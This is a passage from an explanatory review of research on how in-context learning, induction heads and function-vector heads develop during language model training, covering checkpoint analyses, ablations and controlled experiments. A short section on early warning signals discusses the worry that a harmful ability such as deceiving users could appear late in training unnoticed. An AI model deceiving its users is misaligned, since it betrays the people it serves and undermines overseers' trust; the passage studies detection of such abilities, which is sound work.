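### A sudden change from evenly spread data

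A sudden change in a model could reflect a sudden change in its training text. For example, a batch of highly repetitive documents at step 1,000 could explain an improvement in copying at that step. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this by tracing induction heads back to individual training passages in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters.

Chen and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more. The result is normally the model's loss, but they measured how well a particular head performs induction and considered only that head's parameters. Testing the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they examined the stretch of training in which the heads form.

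The most influential 10% of passages accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many were repetitive text, such as LaTeX, XML, program code and database records. One just repeated the letters "Aczg".

Chen and colleagues then retrained the models to check these estimates. Removing the influential passages, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating randomly chosen passages made almost no difference. The heads eventually reached about the same strength whether the influential passages were removed or repeated, so these passages affect when the heads form much more than how strong they become.

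The influential passages were spread evenly over the period, although the heads formed suddenly. This even spread is unsurprising because developers usually shuffle their training text. Chen and colleagues then replaced the influential passages from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training. The replacements worked about as well. The heads continued to develop even when the model trained on only a random 5% of the passages in that period.

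This is good evidence that the jump comes from how the model learns, not from the text it is training on at the time. Chen and colleagues think the effect of the training text accumulates steadily until it reaches a threshold. That fits their results, but they don't measure what accumulates. Researchers have proposed mathematical theories to explain why so little is visible during the plateau before the jump.

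The same retraining runs also provide evidence on whether induction heads cause the jump in the in-context learning score. When Chen and colleagues strengthened the heads, a closely related score improved, and when they weakened the heads, it got worse. Unlike the removal tests, this evidence comes from training ordinary language models. But repetitive text could also improve copying through other parts of the model, and Chen and colleagues accept that something like this may contribute.

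### What a flat score can hide

After the jump, the in-context learning score barely changes for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues warn against concluding from this that in-context learning is complete after the first 1 or 2% of training. As in comparisons of model sizes, the reason is that the loss at the 50th token keeps falling, so a model may need new methods to keep its loss later in the context 0.4 nats lower. They consider their case for induction heads stronger at the jump itself than at the end of training.

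Xu's results show that an induction circuit can change a lot even when it appears stable. In all three models, about two thirds of the heads in the final circuit already met Xu's criterion within the first 0.3 to 2% of training. But the early and final circuits overlapped by only about a third, because many of the early heads later dropped out.

A made-up example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose 20 heads perform induction early on and 12 do so at the end, with eight in both groups. Those eight make up two thirds of the final 12, but only a third of the 24 different heads in the two groups combined.

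Xu also removed groups of heads to see which still mattered. Some of the early heads no longer contributed to copying because they had become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Others now attended to the previous occurrence of the current token. They no longer counted as induction heads but still helped the circuit work, so the overlap of a third overstates how much the mechanism changed.

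Early heads can also persist. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) traced the twelve strongest induction heads in a finished model with 3 billion parameters back to four heads in the four-layer model it grew from. The model was enlarged during training by duplicating layers, and most of the twelve descended from heads that had performed induction early in training. Because this method deliberately copies heads, the result is weak evidence of how long they last in ordinary training.

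### Whether the jump is few-shot learning

The jump is in the loss-based measure of in-context learning. Models may or may not also learn to do tasks from examples at that point, because copying doesn't always help with a task. The translation prompt from the beginning, for example, ends with "goodbye->", so its last token is an arrow. An induction head would find the earlier arrows and promote the tokens that followed them, "bonjour" and "merci", which are both wrong. Copying does help on other tasks. If every example ends in "Label: positive" or "Label: negative", an induction head will promote those two words after the next "Label:". A model that used to continue with something irrelevant would then be right about half the time, without having learned anything about how to classify the reviews.

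Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads can do more than this. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copy random sequences and also match more abstract patterns. One of these heads worked on a sentence given in English, French and German. As the model translated, the head attended to the word in the earlier language that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. On a range of similar problems, this head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type.

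The same head can do both literal copying and something close to few-shot classification. But Olsson and colleagues chose these heads as examples and call them anecdotal. These examples don't show that most few-shot learning works this way, or that the heads could already do both when they first formed.

Yin and Steinhardt provide more systematic evidence. They found that few-shot accuracy in fully trained models depends mainly on function-vector heads. To identify these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. If this made the right answer more likely, the head must carry information about the task.

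Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of each did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But function-vector heads typically score higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads, which suggests that the two kinds are related.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both kinds of head through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply and then levelled off. Function-vector heads became noticeable at about step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. These steps are approximate because each model had only eight checkpoints, but the gap between them is large. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found the same order in its models.

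Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually throughout training, so it followed neither curve exactly. The heads that matter most to a finished model therefore can't explain the start of the rise. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produce the early improvement and function-vector heads the later one. Their removal tests don't contradict this, because those tests show only which heads a finished model needs.

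Many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores rose with those of other induction heads at about step 1,000, then fell as their function-vector scores increased. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They think induction may be a simple mechanism that the model later replaces with a better one. The heads may instead keep performing induction while taking on other functions, which would spread out their attention and lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. Some function-vector heads never performed induction, so induction can't be a necessary first stage for every head.

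If induction heads were the main source of few-shot learning, training a model to form more of them should improve its few-shot scores. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They added snippets to the training text, each made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At first, half of the natural passages came with a snippet, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. The control models were trained only on natural text, with the same amount of computation.

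In the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more of them. Average few-shot scores on 14 standard tests differed by about a point or less at each size. These averages were only 22 to 24%, so many of the tests were probably too hard for models of this size to reveal a difference. A set of 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, is more informative. The two smaller models did about equally well on these with and without snippets, while the largest did clearly better with natural text alone.

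Sabry and Belz conclude that producing a mechanism is not enough to make a model depend on it. Their results support this at the two smaller sizes. At a billion parameters, the evidence is less clear because the snippets didn't increase induction. The model trained on natural text had stronger induction heads in the earlier layers, and 12 heads with a positive copying score, compared with six in the model trained with snippets. Its few-shot scores were better too, as one would expect if induction helps. The snippets also replaced some natural text and raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.17 nats in the smallest model and 0.06 in the largest, which could have cancelled out a benefit from better copying.

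They then removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The figures below are the relative changes in the average score on the simpler tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
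| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones in every case, and the most harm in models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz think the snippets created spare induction heads that could replace the missing ones. The smallest model improved by 17% after losing random heads, which suggests that the measurements are noisy.

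Part of the loss in the table may come from induction heads that also carry function vectors, which Sabry and Belz didn't spare. Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar loss when they removed induction heads without sparing those heads. When they did spare them, the loss in models above a billion parameters shrank to the level of removing random heads. This could partly explain why the losses in the table seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot accuracy hardly depends on induction heads.

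Neither study shows whether a model needs induction heads early in training to develop function-vector heads later. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing this by removing induction heads during training. If function-vector heads then failed to form, the early jump would be a precondition for few-shot learning, even though most of the improvement in few-shot accuracy comes long after it.

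## Training checkpoints: slower progress on harder in-context tasks

Copying a repeated sequence is one of the simplest ways to use a prompt. Niu and colleagues tested whether harder ways develop on the same timetable. They designed six tasks, gave the Pythia models 1,000 prompts for each, and counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct token the highest probability. The examples here are made up:

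| Task | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | lamp river coat stone, some random words, lamp river coat | stone |
| Copying with gaps | The same, with extra random words inserted | stone |
| Word position | lamp river coat stone → river; desk rain horse key → | rain |
| Word content | Lists with "lamp" → A; lists with "rain" → B; coat lamp key → | A |
| Translation | apple → Apfel; dog → Hund; house → | Haus |
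| Counterfactual | A prompt that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then asks which city it is in | Rome |

The first four tasks use random tokens, while translation also requires knowing vocabulary. In the counterfactual task, the model has to follow the prompt even though it contradicts what the model learned in training.

### Copying starts with common tokens

Up to step 512, Pythia-12B copied even the most common tokens correctly less than 1% of the time. At step 1,000 it copied common tokens much better than rare ones. By steps 2,000 to 4,000 the gap had narrowed, but it never closed. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token is from its number in the model's vocabulary, because tokenizers usually add the most frequent pieces of text first. The correlation between this number and copying accuracy was about 0.95 in magnitude when copying first appeared, and settled at about 0.7 from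 step 20,000 onwards.

Olsson and colleagues described induction as a rule that works whatever the two tokens are. Niu and colleagues' result suggests that the rule is general but works more reliably for some tokens than for others, and that more training doesn't fix this.

The jump in copying between steps 512 and 1,000 also shows up in a continuous metric, the log probability of the right token. This had been falling until then, probably because the model was learning which words usually follow which and so assigned less and less probability to random sequences. Someone extrapolating this metric from the first 512 steps would have predicted that copying would get worse.

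### Jumps and climbs across model sizes

Niu and colleagues write that copying develops in much the same way in models of every size. However, they followed only models with at least 410 million parameters through training, on the grounds that smaller ones could not copy. The scores of the finished models suggest that the smaller ones matter most for the dispute:

| Parameters | Copying, ten-token pattern | Copying, one-token pattern | Copying with ten-token gaps | Word content | Second word of four |
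|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| 70 million | 4.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| 160 million | 51.8% | 4.1% | 8.7% | 55.2% | 2.8% |
| 410 million | 99.3% | 38.1% | 45.2% | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| 2.8 billion | 99.7% | 52.1% | 76.1% | 96.4% | 18.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 99.8% | 51.4% | 58.9% | 99.4% | 24.2% |
| 12 billion | 99.9% | 62.0% | 70.7% | 99.4% | 22.4% |

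With a ten-token pattern, accuracy rises from 5% to 99% over a sixfold increase in model size. The smallest models do no better than picking at random from the roughly 20 different tokens in the prompt, which would score around 5%. This sharp rise fits Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. It is also a little puzzling, because induction heads start to form at about the same training step regardless of model size. The small models' induction heads may be too weak to make the right token the most probable one, or the models may have needed longer training, as Baherwani and colleagues' results on a similar repetition task suggest.

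With a one-token pattern, which gives the model less to match on, accuracy is only 4% at 160 million parameters and then rises slowly to 62% in larger models. Whether copying improves suddenly or gradually with model size therefore depends partly on how hard the copying is.

Word content looks like a better case of gradual growth, as the score roughly doubles at each of the first few sizes, but the early gains could come entirely from learning the form of the answer. This version of the task has only two labels, so a model that has learned only to answer with one of them would score about 50%. That could account for the whole climb from 6% to 55%, and learning the rule could account for the rise to 97%.

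The largest models never learned to pick the second word of four, as they did not clearly beat the 25% expected from guessing among the four words. They did much better on the first and last words, where Pythia-12B scored 78% and 90%. Larger models do not always do better. On copying with gaps, the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 17 points below the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

### Translation and its scaling law

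Translation accuracy kept improving until late in training, with no jump between steps 512 and 1,000, and larger models did better. This is the study's best evidence for the gradual account, and it is more convincing because performance rose gradually even on a thresholded metric.

The score is an average over about 200 common nouns, so it would climb smoothly even if the model learned each noun suddenly at a different time. A model could also get about 10% of the French list right by copying the English words, because more than 20 of them have the same spelling in both languages ("orange", "train", "village").

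The claim that this growth is predictable rests on a formula fitted to each model's best checkpoint:

```
performance ~ −2.77 × 10^−7 × N^0.6675        (N is the number of parameters)
```

The formula can't be right as printed. It gives negative accuracies that fall with size, from −0.16 at 410 million parameters to −1.48 at 12 billion. Removing the minus sign doesn't help, because the largest model's accuracy would then be 148%. The measured scores rise steadily with size, so the mistake is probably in how the formula was written down, but nobody could use the printed version to predict another model's accuracy.

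Even a corrected version of the formula would have limits. Niu and colleagues also say that in-context learning follows a scaling law in training time, but the formula's only variable is model size. Using the best checkpoint hides any dips in performance, and a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which checkpoint would be best.

Other studies of forecasting benchmark scores disagree. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, and that it extrapolates better than predicting the loss first and then the accuracy from the loss. Their law assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. The Pythia models don't fit this assumption because they were all trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest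 had more than 800 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined an earlier study's results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Changing the experimental set-up could also make a predictable trend disappear. Neither paper isolates in-context learning, but given their results, a good fit on one task is weak evidence of a similar fit on others.

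Scores on the counterfactual task fluctuated heavily through training, even after Niu and colleagues averaged each one with its neighbours. They consider this natural for the hardest of their tasks, which is fair, but "gradual and predictable" describes only one of the six tasks, since the four with random tokens peaked early and the counterfactual task followed no clear trend.

### A task where copying gives the wrong answer

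A score on translation can't reveal how a model used the examples. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying an example and following a rule lead to different answers. A shortened prompt of this kind, with invented words, looks like this:

```
old tib = tib-ra
new moc = moc-su
here fleb = fleb-on
there gan = gan-ket
old here pid = pid-ra-on
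new here lorb = lorb-su-on
new there dask = dask-su-ket
old there vim =
```

"Old" adds -ra and "there" adds -ket, so the right answer is vim-ra-ket. No line in the prompt combines "old" with "there". The closest example is "old here pid", and a model that copies its endings will write vim-ra-on. Every prompt has new words and endings, so the model can't rely on anything it has memorised.

Yang and colleagues scored the answers in three ways. They compared the probabilities of the right answer and the copied one. They checked whether the right answer beat all the other combinations of endings (vim-ra-on, vim-su-ket and vim-su-on), which would happen 25% of the time by chance. They also had the model write its own answer without any options.

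They also wanted to know which part of the prompt the answer depended on. For this they used the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers:

```
m = ln(probability of right answer) − ln(probability of copied answer)
```

If the model gives vim-ra-ket a probability of 2% and vim-ra-on 6%, m is −1.1 nats, and a positive m would mean that it prefers the right answer. The test then has three steps:

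1. Stop the last position in the prompt from attending to "-on" in the closest example, and recalculate m. If the model was relying on that ending, m rises.
2. Restore it, then block the word "there" in the last line instead. If the model was relying on the request, m falls.
3. Subtract the size of the second change from the size of the first. The result, D, is positive if the closest example has more control over the answer and negative if the request does.

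In Qwen3-8B, blocking the closest ending changed m by 0.87 nats and blocking the request changed it by 10.41, so D was −9.54. In the Pythia models, blocking the closest ending had about twice as much effect as blocking the request. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, blocking the closest ending moved m from −2.1 to +2.6, reversing the model's preference.

Because Yang and colleagues intervene on the model, D is better evidence of what the answer depends on than the attention weights alone would be. But D also depends on how strongly the model already prefers the right answer, since a stronger preference can fall further when the model can't see the request.

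### The order of events in OLMo-2-7B

Yang and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B most closely. They fitted S-shaped curves to its scores and read off when each one passed a threshold:

| What the model does | Threshold | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the new made-up word | 85% | 11 billion |
| Adds the right ending for the first attribute alone | 70% | 76 billion |
| Writes a combination that the prompt shows | 50% | 224 billion |
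| Adds the right ending for the second attribute alone | 70% | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the request than on the closest example | D below zero | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the missing combination first of four | 25% | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination unaided | 15% | 3.6 trillion |

By about 340 billion tokens, the model could do every part of the task separately. It then trained on more than another trillion tokens before it ranked the missing combination first more often than chance. On a fresh set of prompts, D changed in the same interval, and accuracy passed chance somewhat later, at 1.8 trillion tokens.

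These dates depend on the thresholds, which differ from row to row. At the end of its main training run, at 3.9 trillion tokens, the model produced the missing form on only 17% of prompts, so it would never have met a 50% threshold for the last row. When accuracy reaches the 25% threshold, it has already been rising for some time, because a model that always picks the copied answer scores zero.

The slow part of this development is gradual when judged by its share of training, since accuracy at ranking the missing combination rose from 25% to 53% over the last 60% of the run. The change in D is harder to classify as gradual or sudden because it falls between two tested checkpoints 294 billion tokens apart.

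The order also depends on the notation. When two-character codes replaced the word endings, the same model ranked the missing combination above chance after only 143 billion tokens, a tenth as many as with word endings. It passed the threshold for writing that combination at about the same point, long before it passed the threshold for writing combinations shown in the prompt. D turned negative at 168 billion tokens, no earlier than accuracy rose. The sequence in the table is therefore well established for word endings in this model, but it isn't a general law of how models learn to combine rules.

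### Which models learn to combine the endings

Of 17 fully trained models, six assigned the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight assigned it 30% or less, and three fell in between. The six that favored the copied answer wrote the correct form on at most 5% of prompts, while the eight that favored the other answer did so on 30–93%.

The six that preferred copying were five Pythia models and the smallest Qwen2.5. Yang and colleagues say the grouping is not an effect of size, since Pythia-12B copies and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B follows the rule. That is true across families. Within the Qwen2.5 family, size matters a great deal:

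| Parameters | Copied answer's share | Right answer ranks first | Writes right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 86% | 1% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 49% | 17% | 4% |
| 3 billion | 10% | 83% | 57% |
| 7 billion | 2% | 95% | 72% |

Between the second and third models, the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first rises from 17% to 83%, although model size only doubles. The copied answer's share changes more evenly. Converted to log odds in favour of the right answer, it gives about −1.8, 0.0, 2.2 and 3.9, a nearly linear rise. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics predicts this pattern, which appears here in a task that requires in-context learning. However, this is only one task, with one model per size.

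The amount of training could explain some of the differences between families. The Pythia models stopped training at 300 billion tokens, before the point where OLMo-2-7B's D began to change. But the amount of training can't explain all the differences, because OLMoE-1B-7B trained on about 5 trillion tokens and never learned the task.

Yang and colleagues also screened 16 other released models. Four of them (Marin-8B, Comma, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo-3-7B) ranked the right answer first on 83–88% of prompts. Apertus-8B managed 42%, and the remaining eleven scored 17% or less. The researchers then followed 17 training runs through their checkpoints: eleven older ones, the four successful models from the screen, and two unsuccessful ones for contrast. Seven of these runs ended above chance. The table gives the first tested checkpoint, in training tokens, at which each of the seven passed three milestones:

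| Training run | D below zero | Right answer more probable than copied one | Right answer ranks first on over 25% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma-v0.1-1T | 545 billion | 818 billion | 818 billion |
| OLMo-3-7B | 600 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| OLMo-2-7B | 630 billion | 630 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 838 billion | 838 billion | 2.0 trillion |
| OLMo-2-13B | 336 billion | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
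| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| Marin-8B | by 2.7 trillion | by 2.7 trillion | by 2.7 trillion |

None of the seven runs passed chance accuracy at a checkpoint before D first turned negative. Two runs fit this pattern less neatly than the table suggests. In OLMo-2-13B, D went back above zero at 630 billion tokens before falling again. In OLMo-7B-0424, D stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion tokens. Accuracy had risen by then, so the lasting change in D came too late to count as a precursor. Marin-8B had passed all three milestones by its first public checkpoint, so it provides no evidence about their order. Four of the seven runs also come from the same developer, the Allen Institute for AI.

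In the ten runs that ended below chance, D never became permanently negative. It fell just below zero at the last checkpoint of OpenLLaMA-7B-v2, and it is unclear whether that run would have learned the task with more training.

Another experiment shows that the unsuccessful models registered the request but generally could not build an answer that wasn't already in the prompt. Yang and colleagues took the internal representation of the requested word from a prompt with a different request and inserted it into the original run. The Pythia models then wrote the form matching the new request 59–69% of the time if that combination already appeared in the prompt, but at most 8% of the time if it didn't.

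### How quickly practice changes the result

The skill appears late in pretraining, but it doesn't take trillions of tokens to learn. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, which strongly preferred to copy, and replaced 3% of its text with documents that define made-up endings and then ask about them. After 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share had fallen from 82% to almost zero, and the model wrote the right form on 56% of test prompts. After a billion tokens, that figure was 99%. The test used new words and endings but the same format as the training documents.

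Ordinary passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect, and neither did suppressing the copying directly. In a smaller model, the researchers penalised ten attention heads for attending to the closest ending until the heads almost stopped doing it, but the model still never wrote the right form. The model apparently had not yet learned the skill, so suppressing the copying could not reveal it.

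The models learned a narrow skill. Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 91–100% on the made-up words after similar practice, but none met the researchers' standard for transfer to other tasks that require combining rules. Practice on exercises adapted from real documents taught SmolLM2-1.7B to follow made-up labels. Its accuracy rose by about 17 points on two classification tests, but its performance on the made-up words did not change.

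This fits the uneven development in Niu and colleagues' tasks. A model may be good at copying, poor at picking out the second word in a list and still improving at translation, because each task depends on a different ability, which has to help the model predict its training text. Ordinary text is full of repetition, so models learn to copy within the first few billion tokens, but it seldom requires combining two newly defined endings.

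### Early signals of harmful abilities

Niu and colleagues say their findings challenge some researchers' worry that a harmful ability, such as deceiving users, could appear late in training without warning. Their reason is that in-context learning develops in a "measurable and transparent manner".

That claim goes well beyond what they tested. None of their tasks involves a harmful ability, and copying, which developed most abruptly, gave no useful warning because the log probability of the right answer fell just before the ability appeared. The translation results support a more modest claim. If a harmful ability develops the way translation did, a developer who has thought to test for it at regular checkpoints will see partial success long before the model is reliable.

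An internal measure could help predict new abilities if it changed before the model's behaviour did. A model turns its final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Niu and colleagues split that calculation into separate directions and measured how strongly any single direction favoured the right answer. The strongest direction peaked at around step 1,000 on all six tasks, including translation, which the model could not yet do well. But because the peak came at the same time for every task, it can't be used to predict which ability will appear next, or when.

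Yang and colleagues' D is more specific, as it turned negative for good only in runs that ended above chance. But it is a poor guide to when accuracy will rise, because the lead time varied from about 270 billion tokens in Comma to more than 2 trillion in SmolLM3-3B and OLMo-2-13B. In three of the six runs where the order of events is known, the right answer became more probable than the copied one at the same checkpoint where D turned negative. Comparing those probabilities is much simpler than measuring D, since they can be read from the model's output without intervening on its attention. D turned negative earlier in the other three runs, including OLMo-2-13B with its reversals. Yang and colleagues worked out the order of events from finished runs, so nobody has yet used D to predict the outcome of a run in progress.

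Varying the number of examples in a prompt gives similar evidence. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced a circuit for abstract rules in three model families and found that it was already working when the prompt contained too few examples for high accuracy. Inserting internal activity from prompts with more examples into prompts with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. A model can therefore score poorly even when the circuit it needs is mostly in place. The experiment didn't vary the amount of training, so it doesn't show how long such a circuit can be present during training before accuracy improves.

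The warning can also disappear when a developer trains a model directly on the task. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on made-up-word prompts and predicted that D would turn negative at least 250 steps before accuracy rose. But accuracy passed chance within 10 to 20 steps and 90% by step 50, while D turned negative at step 20. At 32 prompts per step, the model went from almost always wrong to almost always right in 1,600 prompts. A developer who checked the model every 250 steps would have seen both changes at once.

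## Controlled training experiments: how data makes in-context learning appear, last or fade

Ordinary text has so many properties that nobody can tell from a language model's checkpoints which of them produced its in-context learning. Researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on artificial data and change one property at a time. They build the data so that during training the network can either read the answer from the prompt or recall it from its weights, which is called in-weights learning. They then test the network on prompts where these two strategies give different answers.

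### A training sequence in full

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, set up the design that most later work follows. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Every character is a class with its own number as a label. The network sees eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing whose label it has to predict. With invented names and labels, a sequence looks like this:

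```
ka(1) 1042    mu(1) 7       ka(2) 1042    ro(1) 388
mu(2) 7       mu(3) 7       ka(3) 1042    ti(1) 951
ka(4) ?
```

The numbers in brackets stand for different drawings of the same character. The label of "ka" is 1042 throughout training, so the network can memorise it over many sequences. It can also find the other drawings of "ka" in the prompt and copy the label next to them. "Mu" appears three times as well, so the network can't rely on giving the most common label in the prompt.

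Chan and colleagues call such a sequence bursty because its classes come in clusters, as names do in a news story. They mixed in non-bursty sequences, in which all the drawings come from randomly chosen classes. The prompt rarely contains the class the network has to identify in these sequences, so the network usually has to rely on its weights.

The test of in-context learning uses two characters that the network never saw in training, with four drawings of each, and randomly assigns them the labels 0 and 1 in every sequence. Memorised labels don't help, and guessing scores 50%. The test of in-weights learning uses familiar characters with their usual labels, but the prompt never includes the character to be labelled, and guessing among 1,600 labels almost always fails.

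### Clustered and rare classes

Chan and colleagues' networks were better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning when a larger share of sequences was bursty, and also when there were more classes. The researchers raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings. With more classes, each one appears less often, so its label takes longer to memorise. This explains only part of the effect, because the network with 1,600 classes was slower to memorise labels even after the same number of encounters with each class. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and a large number of classes.

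In-context learning also became stronger when a class could have several labels, provided the label stayed the same within a sequence, much as a word with several meanings usually keeps one of them within a document. More variation among the drawings of a character strengthened it too. This surprised the researchers because variation makes the task harder, but it apparently hindered memorising more than copying.

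In these experiments, the networks ended up with one kind of learning or the other, whereas language models plainly have both. Chan and colleagues got both by making some classes much more common than others:

```
probability of a class ∝ 1 / rank^α
```

When α is 0, all classes are equally common, and the networks learned only in context. When α is 3, the three most common classes make up 97% of the data, and in-context learning disappeared. When α is 1, the hundredth most common class appears a hundredth as often as the first, and the network memorised the ten most common classes but could still learn new ones from the prompt. Word frequencies in natural languages follow the same pattern, with α close to 1, although Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the rest of the training set-up.

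The data alone were not enough. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one element at a time, never beat chance on the in-context test, even with the same data and as many parameters.

Chan and colleagues report effects that grow gradually with each property of the data, and they describe no sudden change during training. Their results fit neither kind of abruptness, but they show that training data can determine whether a network of fixed size learns in context. Any threshold in model size therefore holds only for a particular kind of data.

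### The number of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many tasks a transformer must practise before it can learn a new one from the prompt. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. Each example contained eight random numbers and an output, their weighted sum plus some noise. The transformer had to predict each next output from up to 16 examples. The researchers trained transformers on fixed task sets of different sizes, with up to about a million tasks.

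The advantage of this problem is that anyone can calculate the best possible answer under either strategy. The memorising method assumes that the task comes from the training set, and averages the weights of all those tasks according to how well each fits the examples. The general method, ridge regression, assumes only that the weights come from a bell-shaped distribution. The difference is easy to see with a single weight. Suppose the training tasks multiplied the input by 1 or by 3, and the prompt shows a new task in which 1 gives 2.5 and 2 gives 5. With the noise variance of 0.25 that Raventós and colleagues used:

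```
fit of weight 1     = exp(−11.25 / 0.5)     (11.25 is the total squared error)
fit of weight 3     = exp(−1.25 / 0.5)
memorising method   → 3.0, because weight 3 fits vastly better
ridge regression    = (1 × 2.5 + 2 × 5) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) ≈ 2.4
```

The true weight is 2.5. The memorising method can't get there because it never met that task.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, its behaviour moved smoothly towards that of ridge regression and eventually matched it.

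Raventós and colleagues trained a transformer for longer on the same set of tasks and found that the effect depended on whether the number of tasks was above a threshold. With fewer than about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 to 32,768), the transformer memorised them better. Above that number, more training brought its predictions closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

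Further training pushes the transformer in opposite directions below and above the threshold, but its performance changes gradually on both sides. Raventós and colleagues infer that the change would become sharp with unlimited training on each task, but this is an extrapolation from finite runs. They report no jump during training.

Making the smaller transformer deeper or wider raised its threshold, presumably because it could then memorise more tasks, but widening the larger one made no difference. With the same training data, a bigger network can therefore be worse at learning new tasks from the prompt, although comparisons of language models usually show the opposite.

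### Learning in stages on Markov chains

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) described abrupt changes during training. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the chances for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Every training sequence came from a new chain with two or three symbols, so the transformer could not memorise the chances and had to estimate them from the prompt.

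Suppose the prompt is A B A B A A B A B A. The transformer learns three ways of predicting the next symbol, one after another:

| Stage | What the prediction uses | Chance that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing in the prompt | 50% |
| Second | How often each symbol occurs (B is four of the ten) | About 40% |
| Third | What came after A earlier (B four times, A once) | 71% |

The third figure is 5/7 because the best estimate adds one to each count. To make this prediction, the transformer forms a version of the induction circuit that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

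The loss fell quickly to the level of the second stage, barely improved for a long time, and then fell quickly again. When a one-layer transformer was trained, its loss never dropped a second time. When Edelman and colleagues used sequences in which the next symbol depends on the previous two, a larger transformer went through four stages, with long plateaus and sudden drops.

They also tested whether the second stage is a useful step towards the third. They trained transformers on chains in which all symbols are equally common, so counting symbols doesn't help. These transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains, so the simpler solution apparently delays the better one. The length of a plateau, and therefore how sudden the next improvement looks, can depend on whether a partly correct strategy improves predictions on the training data.

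In-context learning can also appear suddenly during training on classification tasks. Reddy studied such a task in 2023 and, according to Edelman and colleagues' summary, found that a three-layer network suddenly forms induction heads as it learns to solve it. This is compatible with the gradual effects of data in Chan and colleagues' experiments, because in-context learning at the end of training could improve gradually as the data becomes more clustered, even if each network acquires the ability in one short period.

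### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues had noticed that in-context learning sometimes declined later in training. Having some non-bursty sequences in the data could explain this, because copying from the prompt can't solve them. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ruled out that explanation by making every sequence bursty, so that copying was always enough. They also trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas Chan and colleagues had stopped at 500,000.

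In-context accuracy rose to a peak and then gradually fell, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. The training loss improved throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have had no reason to stop training.

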